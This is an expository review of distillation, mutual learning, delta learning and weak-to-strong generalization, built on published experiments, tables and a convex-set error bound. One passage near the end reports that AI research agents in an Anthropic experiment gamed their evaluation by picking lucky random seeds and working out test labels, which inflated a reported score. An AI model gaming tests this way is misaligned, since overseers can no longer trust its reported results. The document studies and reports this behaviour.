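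Much of the recent discussion about reasoning starts from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025). They trained ten models on worked solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One experiment compared solutions from a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. The other compared short and long solutions from two models with 32 billion parameters each. The table gives some of the trained models' average scores (%) on five benchmarks.

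| Student | 3B teacher | 72B teacher | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 18.5 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, one of them by less than a point. Solution length mattered more, and all five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, by up to 7.1 points. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 45.8%, about six points more than with either teacher alone, when a fifth of its training solutions came from the 72-billion-parameter teacher and the rest from the small one.

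The small Llama student is the same model that did not clearly gain from a stronger peer under HACPO. It might be bad at learning from text unlike its own, but it did gain in the three-model run, so this explanation is uncertain.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated these experiments and compared the students' scores before and after training. Most students got worse, whichever teacher they had. The experiments therefore mostly compared how much harm each teacher did, and it would usually have been better not to distil at all.

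They also questioned how Li, Yue and colleagues chose the training data, which included only problems that both teachers had solved. This choice isolates the effect of the teachers' writing, but it excludes the problems that only the stronger teacher can solve, which may be the main reason to use the stronger teacher.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks on which teachers outscored students by more than 30 points on average, and had each teacher supply all its correct solutions. With Qwen2.5 teachers of 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, distillation helped reliably on 11 tasks. On eight of those 11, the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher, at least to some extent. They saw this pattern on only two of ten tasks when they compared a teacher that wrote short solutions with one that wrote long ones.

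On tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, the better teacher's students performed at least as well as the other's. Most of that advantage came from having more correct solutions to learn from. On two tasks, the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many, and its lead largely disappeared when both teachers supplied solutions to the same problems. Each task had only about 100 test examples, and most results come from single runs. In repeats of four tasks with three seeds, no capacity gap was consistent across the seeds.

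The best teacher can also depend on how long the student trains. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) fits a formula to students trained on a teacher's predictions of ordinary text. It finds that improving the teacher helps the student up to a point and then hurts, and that this point depends on how well the student could learn without a teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a longer training budget for the student changes which teacher is best. Model size alone therefore can't determine when a gap is too wide.

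### Why the teacher's score is a poor guide

In on-policy distillation, where a teacher guides the student's own attempts, some of the best-scoring teachers have done worst. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base four teachers. The highest-scoring teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with extra GRPO training, but its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The most effective teacher was a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same kind of extra training, whose own score was the second highest of the four.

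Wang and colleagues explain this with a measure they call informativeness. For each attempt $y$ by the student, let $d(y)$ be the average over its tokens of $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_{\text{student}})$. Informativeness is

$$\mathcal I=\mathbb E[d(y)\mid y\text{ right}]-\mathbb E[d(y)\mid y\text{ wrong}].$$

The strongest teacher's guidance consistently favoured the student's wrong attempts over its right ones, so distillation tended to push the student towards its own mistakes. The most effective teacher's guidance also favoured wrong attempts at first, but later favoured right ones.

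Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used the same student, and their 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with GRPO did better than an ordinary Qwen3-4B. The most likely reason for the different result is that the teachers started from different versions of the model. Li, Zuo and colleagues started from the base version, and their student was also a base model. At the start of training, that teacher and the student agreed more often on which tokens were likely to come next. Wang and colleagues appear to have started from the version that had already been through further training.

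The two studies also disagree about what goes wrong. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that even failing teachers generally preferred the student's correct attempts to its incorrect ones. They suspect that the overall signal is sound but that small changes to the student barely improve its agreement with the teacher, which gives training little guidance. If Wang and colleagues are right, one could reject a bad teacher by checking its preferences on a few hundred marked attempts, but some bad teachers would pass that check if Li, Zuo and colleagues are right.

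A teacher can also be much stronger than its student and have nothing new to teach it. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 939,000 examples of instructions and responses, then used it to teach an 8-billion-parameter model. The teacher averaged 66.4% on five benchmarks. The student averaged 51.5% with the teacher and 51.6% when it trained on the same examples without it. The student gained about four points from a different 70-billion-parameter teacher that had learned from a larger and more varied dataset.

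## Learning from a weaker model's probabilities and from its mistakes

Distillation usually runs from a stronger model to a weaker one. Researchers have also run it in both directions at once, and from the weaker model to the stronger one, and the stronger model has often improved. It is less clear whether the improvement came from anything the weaker model had learned.

### Matching each other's predictions

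In *Deep Mutual Learning*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of image classifiers together from scratch. Each network minimised its own classification error plus a penalty for differing from the other's predicted probabilities. On an image whose correct class is $y$, the first network's loss is

$$L_1=-\log p_1(y)+\sum_k p_2(k)\log\frac{p_2(k)}{p_1(k)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities for each class $k$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the networks agree. The second network's loss swaps the two roles. After the first network updates, both predict again, and then the second one updates.

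Suppose an image shows a cat, and the possible classes are cat, dog and truck. The stronger network's loss has two parts, and the pushes below are the changes they would make to each class's logit.

| Class | Label | Stronger network | Weaker network | Push from label | Push from weaker network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
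| Truck | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The label gives dog and truck the same probability, zero. The weaker network is less sure about the cat, but its prediction also shows that the image looks more like a dog than a truck. In effect, the stronger network trains towards the average of the label and the weaker network's prediction, which is 0.8 for cat, 0.175 for dog and 0.025 for truck. The right class always keeps at least half of this target, so dog can't get a larger share than cat even if the weaker network mistakes the cat for a dog.

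The larger network became more accurate in the original tests, though sometimes only slightly. These are accuracies (%) on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

| Network | Peer | Peer's accuracy alone | Network alone | With peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (36.5 million parameters) | ResNet-32 (0.5 million) | 68.99 | 78.69 | 78.96 |
| WRN-28-10 | MobileNet (3.3 million) | 73.65 | 78.69 | 80.28 |
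| WRN-28-10 | Another WRN-28-10 | 78.69 | 78.69 | 80.28 and 80.08 |
| MobileNet | ResNet-32 | 68.99 | 73.65 | 76.13 |
| MobileNet | Another MobileNet | 73.65 | 73.65 | 76.21 and 76.10 |

With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the gain of 0.27 from ResNet-32 could be due to chance. The gain of 1.59 from MobileNet is more convincing, and is as large as the gain from an equally strong peer. The smaller networks in these mixed pairs usually gained more. On a second task, recognising the same person in different camera views, the larger network's score rose only from 65.26 to 65.34, while its smaller peer's rose from 46.07 to 52.87.

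Zhang, Xiang and colleagues think the benefit comes from the probabilities that the networks give to wrong classes. A network trained alone ends up giving almost all the probability to the label on every training image. A network trained by mutual learning keeps its predictions more spread out, and its training loss rises less when random noise is added to its parameters, which often goes with better results on new images. With five networks, they also averaged the peers' predictions into a single target. The average was more accurate than any one peer's predictions, but networks trained on it did worse, apparently because it left less probability on the wrong classes. If a less accurate target can work better because it is more spread out, the benefit may not come mainly from a peer's knowledge.

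### How much of the gain needs a teacher

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, tested this by reversing the usual direction of distillation. They trained a small network, froze it, and used its predictions to help train a larger, more accurate one. ResNet18 alone reaches 75.87% accuracy on CIFAR-100. It gained 1.41 points with MobileNetV2 (68.38%) as its teacher and 1.48 points with ShuffleNetV2 (70.34%).

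Very inaccurate teachers also helped. After one pass through the training data, ResNet18 classified only 15.48% of test images correctly. Using it as a teacher still raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 2.27 points, compared with 2.67 for the fully trained ResNet18.

Their explanation is that distillation resembles label smoothing, a standard technique that needs no teacher. Label smoothing replaces the label $q$ with a mixture of the label and a uniform distribution $u$. Distillation mixes in the teacher's prediction $p^t$ instead:

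$$q_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\alpha)q+\alpha u,\qquad q_{\text{distil}}=(1-\alpha)q+\alpha p^t.$$

In the cat example, smoothing with $\alpha=0.3$ gives a target of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while the target made with the weaker network's help was 0.8, 0.175 and 0.025. Both assign 0.8 to the cat, so only the split between dog and truck requires a teacher. The stronger network already predicts 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the smoothed label would leave it unchanged.

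For ResNet18, that extra information made almost no difference. Label smoothing alone added 1.39 points, within 0.1 of what either weaker network added, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.3. MobileNetV2 gained only 0.94 points from label smoothing, so the match doesn't hold for every network. But Yuan and colleagues designed an artificial teacher that always favours the right class and treats all the wrong ones alike. It added 2.50 points to MobileNetV2, close to the 2.67 from a real, stronger teacher.

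The two strongest networks gained more from previously trained copies of themselves than from weaker networks. DenseNet121 gained 0.51 and 0.79 points from two weaker networks and 1.22 from its own copy. ResNeXt29 gained 0.50 and 0.59 from weaker networks and 1.05 from its own copy.

Still, predictions must offer more than softness. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that every distilled student in its tests beat a student trained with label smoothing. Teachers trained with smoothing were more accurate but produced worse students, which suggests that smoothing had removed something useful from their predictions. However, this was distillation in the usual direction, from a stronger model to a weaker one, so it doesn't show that a weaker model's predictions contain anything a stronger model needs.

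The mutual-learning results weakly suggest that a weaker model's probabilities may carry useful knowledge, beyond the benefit of softer targets. If MobileNet helped the large network only by softening its targets, we might expect ResNet-32 to help about as much, but it helped far less. Those experiments had no label-smoothing control, so we can't say how much of MobileNet's contribution was knowledge.

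### Two copies with different training mixtures

*Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reports a better test, in which two copies of the same language model were trained on worked examples in mathematics, medicine, law and general instructions. Each copy learned from the correct text and from the other copy's probabilities for each next token.

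The copies could draw on the same examples in different proportions. Proportional sampling follows the size of each dataset, so about 59% of examples are mathematics and 5% are medicine. Smoothed sampling reduces mathematics to about 37% and raises medicine to about 17%. The scores below are averages (%) over six benchmarks for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Training | One copy | Other copy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, proportional and smoothed | 22.83 | 22.97 |
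| Together, both proportional | 22.50 | 22.45 |
| Together, both smoothed | 23.18 | 22.22 |
| Together, proportional and smoothed | 24.07 | 23.92 |
| The same, with adaptive exchange | 25.03 | 24.54 |

Three of the four copies with a same-mixture partner did worse than a copy trained alone on that mixture. Those copies also received soft predictions, so softness alone probably doesn't explain why copies with different mixtures gained about a point each. The same-mixture results come from single runs, but the gains for the different-mixture pair appeared again with two more random seeds.

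The two copies have almost equal solo averages, so neither is clearly weaker overall, but their scores differ by subject. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the proportional copy scored higher on GSM8K (58.5% to 50.4%), while the smoothed copy scored higher on a law benchmark (35.8% to 28.5%). A copy that is weaker in one subject can therefore be a useful teacher in another.

The adaptive version decides how strongly each copy should follow the other in each subject. It works in four steps:

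1. Each copy first trains alone for 3,000 steps.
2. At regular intervals, the method makes three short trial runs from the current pair of models. They lower, keep or raise the weight on the partner's predictions.
3. It scores both models on validation questions after each trial and then discards the trial's changes.
4. For each subject and each direction, it adopts the change that gave the learner its best score.

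With the 8-billion-parameter model, this brought both copies to about 63% on GSM8K and to 34.2% and 36.4% on the law benchmark. Both the stronger and the weaker copy improved on these two tests. In medicine, the weaker copy improved on both benchmarks, but the stronger one scored slightly lower than before.

Some of the benefit is available without any exchange. When Li, Feng and colleagues trained the two 1-billion-parameter copies separately and then averaged their parameters, the combined model scored 24.08%, as high as either copy in the fixed exchange. A single model with a good method for balancing subjects reached 24.16% after twice as many passes through the data. Adaptive exchange averaged 24.6% for both copies over three seeds, about half a point more than either alternative. A simpler rule, in which whichever copy is better at a subject teaches the other, reached about 24.4%.

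### Training against a weak model's mistakes

A weaker model can also serve as a contrast. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, reuse an earlier version of the model being trained. Their idea is that the early version still finds some wrong answers tempting, and that a stronger model can learn to reject those answers more firmly. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a base model on worked solutions for one pass. The base model becomes the weak model and the fine-tuned one the strong model.
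2. Run both on the training examples and measure how uncertain each is about the next token. Choose examples mainly where the strong model is still uncertain, with some extra weight where the two models' uncertainty differs.
3. On those examples, average the two models' logits and train the mixture to predict the correct token.
4. Discard the weak model and keep the strong one, which then runs alone at no extra cost.

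With $\lambda$ as the strong model's share, 0.5 in the main experiments, the mixture is

$$z_{\text{mix}}=\lambda z_{\text{strong}}+(1-\lambda)z_{\text{weak}}.$$

In ordinary fine-tuning, the size of the gradient that lowers a wrong token's logit equals the probability the model gives that token. Once the strong model gives a tempting wrong token only 2% probability, further training corrects it little. Mixing in the weak model's logits raises that probability and so increases the gradient, but the strong model receives only a fraction $\lambda$ of it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the strong model is therefore corrected more than in ordinary fine-tuning only where mixing more than doubles the wrong token's probability.

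The example below also includes a case that Chen and colleagues don't test, in which the weak model provides no information and gives every token a logit of zero.

| Token | Strong logit | Weak logit | Push, ordinary training | Push, mixed with weak model | Push, mixed with know-nothing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 3 | +0.020 | +0.064 | +0.078 |
| Tempting error | 2 | 3 | −0.018 | −0.059 | −0.057 |
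| Silly error | 0 | 0 | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.021 |

Mixing with the weak model makes the push against the tempting error more than three times as strong. But the know-nothing model strengthens it almost as much, because it also makes the mixture less certain. The weak model's knowledge mainly helps concentrate the correction on the tempting error, with little going to the silly one. This is the label-smoothing problem again, and a run with constant logits in place of the weak model would show how much that focus helps.

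The gains over ordinary fine-tuning are large given how little training the method adds. Both methods used two passes in total. The scores are average accuracies (%).

| Base model | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, weak-driven | Code, ordinary | Code, weak-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.4 | 56.3 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.7 | 54.1 | 26.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2 | 69.1 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
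| Qwen3-8B | 66.9 | 72.8 | 53.8 | 56.2 |

For Qwen3-4B, training took 4 hours 49 minutes instead of 4 hours 30 minutes. Part of the gain came from choosing better examples rather than from the weak model. On three mathematics benchmarks, choosing better examples alone raised the average from 54.4% to 56.3%. Mixing alone raised it to 58.2%, and the two together raised it to 59.9%.

The main results come from single runs, but Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B three times at each of several mixing shares. On six mathematics benchmarks, these runs averaged 74.4% with equal shares and 67.6% when the weak model's share was a tenth. The ordinary fine-tuned model averaged 67.0% on the same six, so the gain nearly disappears at the smaller share.

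Other results don't fit the idea that the weak model's mistakes alone explain the strong model's improvement. The algorithm updates both models during mixing, although some passages in the paper describe the weak one as frozen. When Chen and colleagues froze it and also left out the selection of examples, the strong model scored 63.2% on MATH-500 instead of 68.8%. A frozen model keeps its mistakes, so if mistakes alone were enough, it should have been at least as good a contrast. The researchers suggest that the two models need to come from the same training run, but the frozen base model was the starting point of that run. Training the two models together may itself matter.

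The choice of weak model also matters. The base model and an early checkpoint worked about equally well, but a checkpoint almost identical to the strong model did much worse. The paper attributes this to the lack of any useful difference between that checkpoint and the strong model.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

A model can also learn from two other models, neither better than itself. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a strong model can improve by learning to prefer a weak model's answers to those of an even weaker model. They use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

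A toy experiment shows how this differs from imitation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After it trained to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After it trained to prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81.1. With the preference reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers had the same number of headings, it stayed at about six. The model learned the direction of the difference and, when trained to prefer more headings, went far beyond either example to a clearly excessive number.

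For the main test, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2% on 11 benchmarks. A larger model wrote each chosen answer and a smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected answer, and no one checked which answer was better.

| Chosen over rejected | Average of the model writing chosen answers | Student's average after training |
|---|---|---|
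| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, from much stronger models | – | 63.0 |

The best pair matched data that had required models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as a judge. However, part of that gain could be ordinary learning from a better model, so this pair is not the clearest evidence that weak answers can teach a strong model. Qwen2.5-3B was about level with the student on average but scored 63.1% on MATH, twice the student's 31.2%. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was 10 points ahead of the student on MATH.

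GSM8K shows more clearly that a much weaker model can help. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% on it, and the student improved from 76.0% to 79.8%. The average gain from this pair is modest, however, falling from about 2 points to 1.4 when MATH is excluded, and the student got slightly worse at programming.

In another test, the weaker model supplied only examples of worse answers. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its average score from 63.9% to 64.3%. Training it with the preference reversed lowered the average to 63.2%.

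Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in a simple classifier. Let $\theta^*$ be the ideal parameters, and let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ be the parameters of the better and worse teachers, all scaled to length one. On average, preference training moves the student along

$$\theta_c-\theta_r.$$

In this model, a teacher with 70% accuracy has a cosine similarity of 0.59 with $\theta^*$, and one with 60% accuracy has 0.31. The difference between them therefore has a component of 0.28 in the direction of $\theta^*$, even though imitating either teacher could make a student with 80% accuracy worse. The difference also contains the teachers' errors. If those errors are unrelated to the student's own, they do little harm at first, and at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student when the models have more than 2,000 parameters. Language models learn from similar text and often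 fail on the same problems, so their errors are probably less independent than the proof requires.

A difference in quality between two weaker models' answers doesn't always help a stronger model learn. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to prefer one 7-billion-parameter model's answers over those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a question-answering test, by 1.3 points. Across seven pairs of models, exact matching against the answer key separated the chosen answer from the rejected one in fewer than a quarter of cases. Most answer pairs must therefore teach something other than which answer is right.

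Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of this in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs of chosen and rejected solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, whether the chosen and rejected solutions were right or wrong. They conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, such as whether each step follows from the last. Some of the gain may also be a general effect of preference training, since the larger model improved even when it was trained to prefer wrong solutions to right ones.

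What the student learns may be less useful still. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two fixed models also differ in style. If a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and $p_r$ of rejected ones, a classifier that sees only that feature can pick the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12|p_c-p_r|.$$

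If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the chosen answer can be identified from bullet points alone 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't remove this shortcut, and the student can satisfy the training objective by copying the style.

In their tests, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.80 points on average when trained on preference data that many models had written and a judge had ranked. It lost 0.14 points on average when the answers to the same prompts came from single pairs of models. Drawing answers from more models helped most students even without a judge, which supports the explanation about style.

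This conflicts with the earlier finding by Geng and colleagues that a single Qwen2.5 pair worked as well as the standard data for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The two studies used students of different sizes and mostly different models to write the answers, and neither study isolates which difference matters.

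## Teaching without a way to check the answers

The gains from shared rollouts depend on a verifier, but many tasks, such as judging which of two chat replies is more helpful, have no automatic check. A weaker agent can still label examples of such a task, but its mistakes look just like its correct answers. Delta learning partly avoids this problem by assuming that one model's answers are usually better than another's. A simpler approach is to train the stronger model on all the weaker model's labels, including the mistakes.

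A stronger model often performs better than the weaker model that labelled its training data, even though some of those labels are wrong. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this effect as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used models from the GPT-4 family and worked in three steps:

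1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best score it could reach.

Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the three scores:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{labeller}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{labeller}}.$$

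A PGR of 0 means that the student only matched its labeller, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ran the same kind of experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. On average, the labellers scored 79.2% and the students scored 82.5%. The same large models scored 86.3% when trained on correct labels. The PGR is 3.3 / 7.1, or about 0.46.

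In the original experiment, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5 on 22 language tasks. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero for the smallest labellers but above 0.4 for some pairs closer in size. Results were worst for predicting which chat reply people prefer, where PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Yet this is the kind of task that most needs a substitute for a verifier.

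The students copied some of their labellers' errors. When the labeller was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping each run at the point of highest accuracy would have raised PGR by about 0.15, but finding that point requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

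Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by also training the student towards its own confident predictions:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f).$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ is the labeller's, and $\hat f$ is $f$ rounded to yes or no. Suppose the labeller gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, which rounds to 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, the student trains towards 0.65 instead of 0.3. For the smallest labeller and largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It relies on the student usually being right when the two models disagree, and it helped little or did harm when they were close in size.

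### What the student could already do

PGR measures progress from the labeller's score, so a student can have a high PGR without learning anything. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports the student's score before training, which PGR leaves out. The table gives average accuracies (%) on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The filtered labels are the ones a separate network rated as reliable.

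| Student | Labeller's score | Student untrained | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1 (itself) | 43.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 (itself) | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

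With unfiltered labels, OLMo2-13B has a PGR of 31.6 / 38.1, or 0.83. But its PGR would have been 0.81 with no training, because it was already 30.7 points ahead of its labeller. Training on the labels added only 0.9 points, or 12% of the 7.4 points that correct labels would have added. That share was higher for the other large students, at 48% for OLMo2-7B and 87% for Qwen3-14B.

The labeller may have contributed little even to those gains. The two smallest models trained on their own labels, which contain no outside knowledge, and still gained about six points each. They probably learned the format of the questions or became more consistent. The larger students might have gained as much from training on their own labels, but the comparison on these questions doesn't include such a run.

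Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 18.9% of AIME mathematics problems. After training, it solved 26.0% with labels from a 1.7-billion-parameter model that solved only 4.3%, 27.2% with labels from a 4-billion-parameter model, and 26.8% with its own labels. Differences of about a point could be chance, so these runs provide no evidence that Qwen3-8B learned more from a weaker model's labels than from its own.

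The experiments by Goel and colleagues had the opposite imbalance. Their labellers were smaller than the students but had already trained on the task, and their average score was 4.1 points higher at the start. By that measure, the "weak" model was the stronger one when it wrote the labels, so part of the student's 7.4-point gain could be ordinary learning from a better teacher.

### Picking out the reliable labels

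The filter in the table works much better than using every label. It is a small network that takes as input the labeller's internal activations at the end of an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. In five of eight cases, students trained on filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on the same number of correct labels, and in one case they were better.

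This method still needs some known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filter on one labelled set of multiple-choice questions and applied it to others. The filter worked less well when the format also changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The method therefore suits a task that has no answer key but closely resembles one that does.

In chess, a student sometimes learns more from filtered labels than from correct ones. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of the puzzles after training on filtered labels from a labeller that solved only 6.9%, and 39.9% after training on correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles. With correct labels for the filtered puzzles, it solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles.

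AI agents have since found methods that do much better on one test. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model labeled chat preferences for a 4-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days.

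The agents could check their test scores as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky random seeds or to work out the correct labels of individual test examples. The 0.97 figure may therefore be too high. But the best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding tasks. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

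Several of these methods depend heavily on what the student has already learned. One method, which has a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal activations for a pattern that separates true from false, without using any labels. It then uses the weak labels to determine which side is "true" and to help choose training examples, so the labels mostly serve to specify the task.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found further support for this view. They tested hundreds of checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models, saved at different points in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. Students began to beat their labellers only after enough pre-training. A weak label may be enough to draw out what the student already knows, but it can't make up for missing knowledge.

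### A bound on the student's error

Why should a student ever beat the labels it trains on? Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions, the student's error is at most the labeller's error minus the disagreement between the two. The conditions are:

- The models predict numbers, and error means the average squared difference.
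- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if only the model's last linear layer trains.
- The correct function is in that set.
- The student finds the function in the set that best fits the labeller's predictions over all possible inputs, not just a sample.

The labeller can make any kind of error. Let $f$ be the correct function, $w$ the labeller's and $s$ the student's, and write $\|g-h\|^2$ for the average squared difference between two functions. The result is

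$$\|s-f\|^2\le\|w-f\|^2-\|s-w\|^2.$$

To prove it, picture the functions as points. The student $s$ is the point in the convex set nearest to the labeller $w$. If we move a fraction $t$ of the way from $s$ towards $f$, we stay inside the set, so we can't get any closer to $w$:

$$\|s+t(f-s)-w\|^2\ge\|s-w\|^2.$$

Expanding the left side, cancelling and dividing by $t$ gives

$$2\langle f-s,\ s-w\rangle+t\|f-s\|^2\ge 0,$$

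where $\langle g,h\rangle$ is the average of the product $g(x)h(x)$. As $t$ shrinks to zero, the second term vanishes, so $\langle f-s,\ s-w\rangle$ can't be negative. Since $f-w$ is the sum of $f-s$ and $s-w$,

$$\|f-w\|^2=\|f-s\|^2+\|s-w\|^2+2\langle f-s,\ s-w\rangle\ \ge\ \|f-s\|^2+\|s-w\|^2,$$

and moving the disagreement to the other side gives the bound.

If the labeller's error is 0.30 and the trained student disagrees with the labeller by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. For example, suppose the correct function is a straight line and the student can learn only straight lines. The labeller's predictions follow a line with the wrong slope, which accounts for 0.20 of its error, plus a wiggle uncorrelated with any straight line, which accounts for the other 0.10. The student's best fit keeps the wrong slope but drops the wiggle, so its error is exactly 0.20.

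The student improves on the labeller here because it can't copy everything. A student flexible enough to fit every label would never disagree with the labeller, so the bound wouldn't guarantee any improvement. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) extends this idea to limits on training, such as the number of labelled examples. The limit has to be tight enough to stop the student from learning the labeller's errors but loose enough for it to learn the correct signal. That fits the early rise and later fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed.

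The improvement can be large in simple models. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks of different widths. In the most favourable case, the student's error scales as the square of the labeller's, so reducing the labeller's error to a tenth would reduce the student's to about a hundredth. With other targets or stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears.

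Most of the tasks above involve choosing between answers, not predicting numbers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the bound to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. When the student's set of functions isn't convex, as happens when all of a neural network's layers are trained, they prove a similar result for mixtures of several strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

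### What the bound leaves out

The bound compares the student only with its labeller. In the example above, the student's error after training is at most 0.20, so a student that started at 0.15 could get worse without violating the bound. Training on its own predictions might also have worked better. Beating the labeller can mean little when the student starts far ahead, as OLMo2-13B did with a 30-point lead.

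We also can't confirm the third condition without correct labels. Suppose again that the labeller's predictions look like a line with a wiggle. Dropping the wiggle makes the student more accurate if the wiggle is a mistake, but less accurate if the correct function has it too. The student disagrees with the labels in the same way in both cases, so comparing them can't show whether the student improved.

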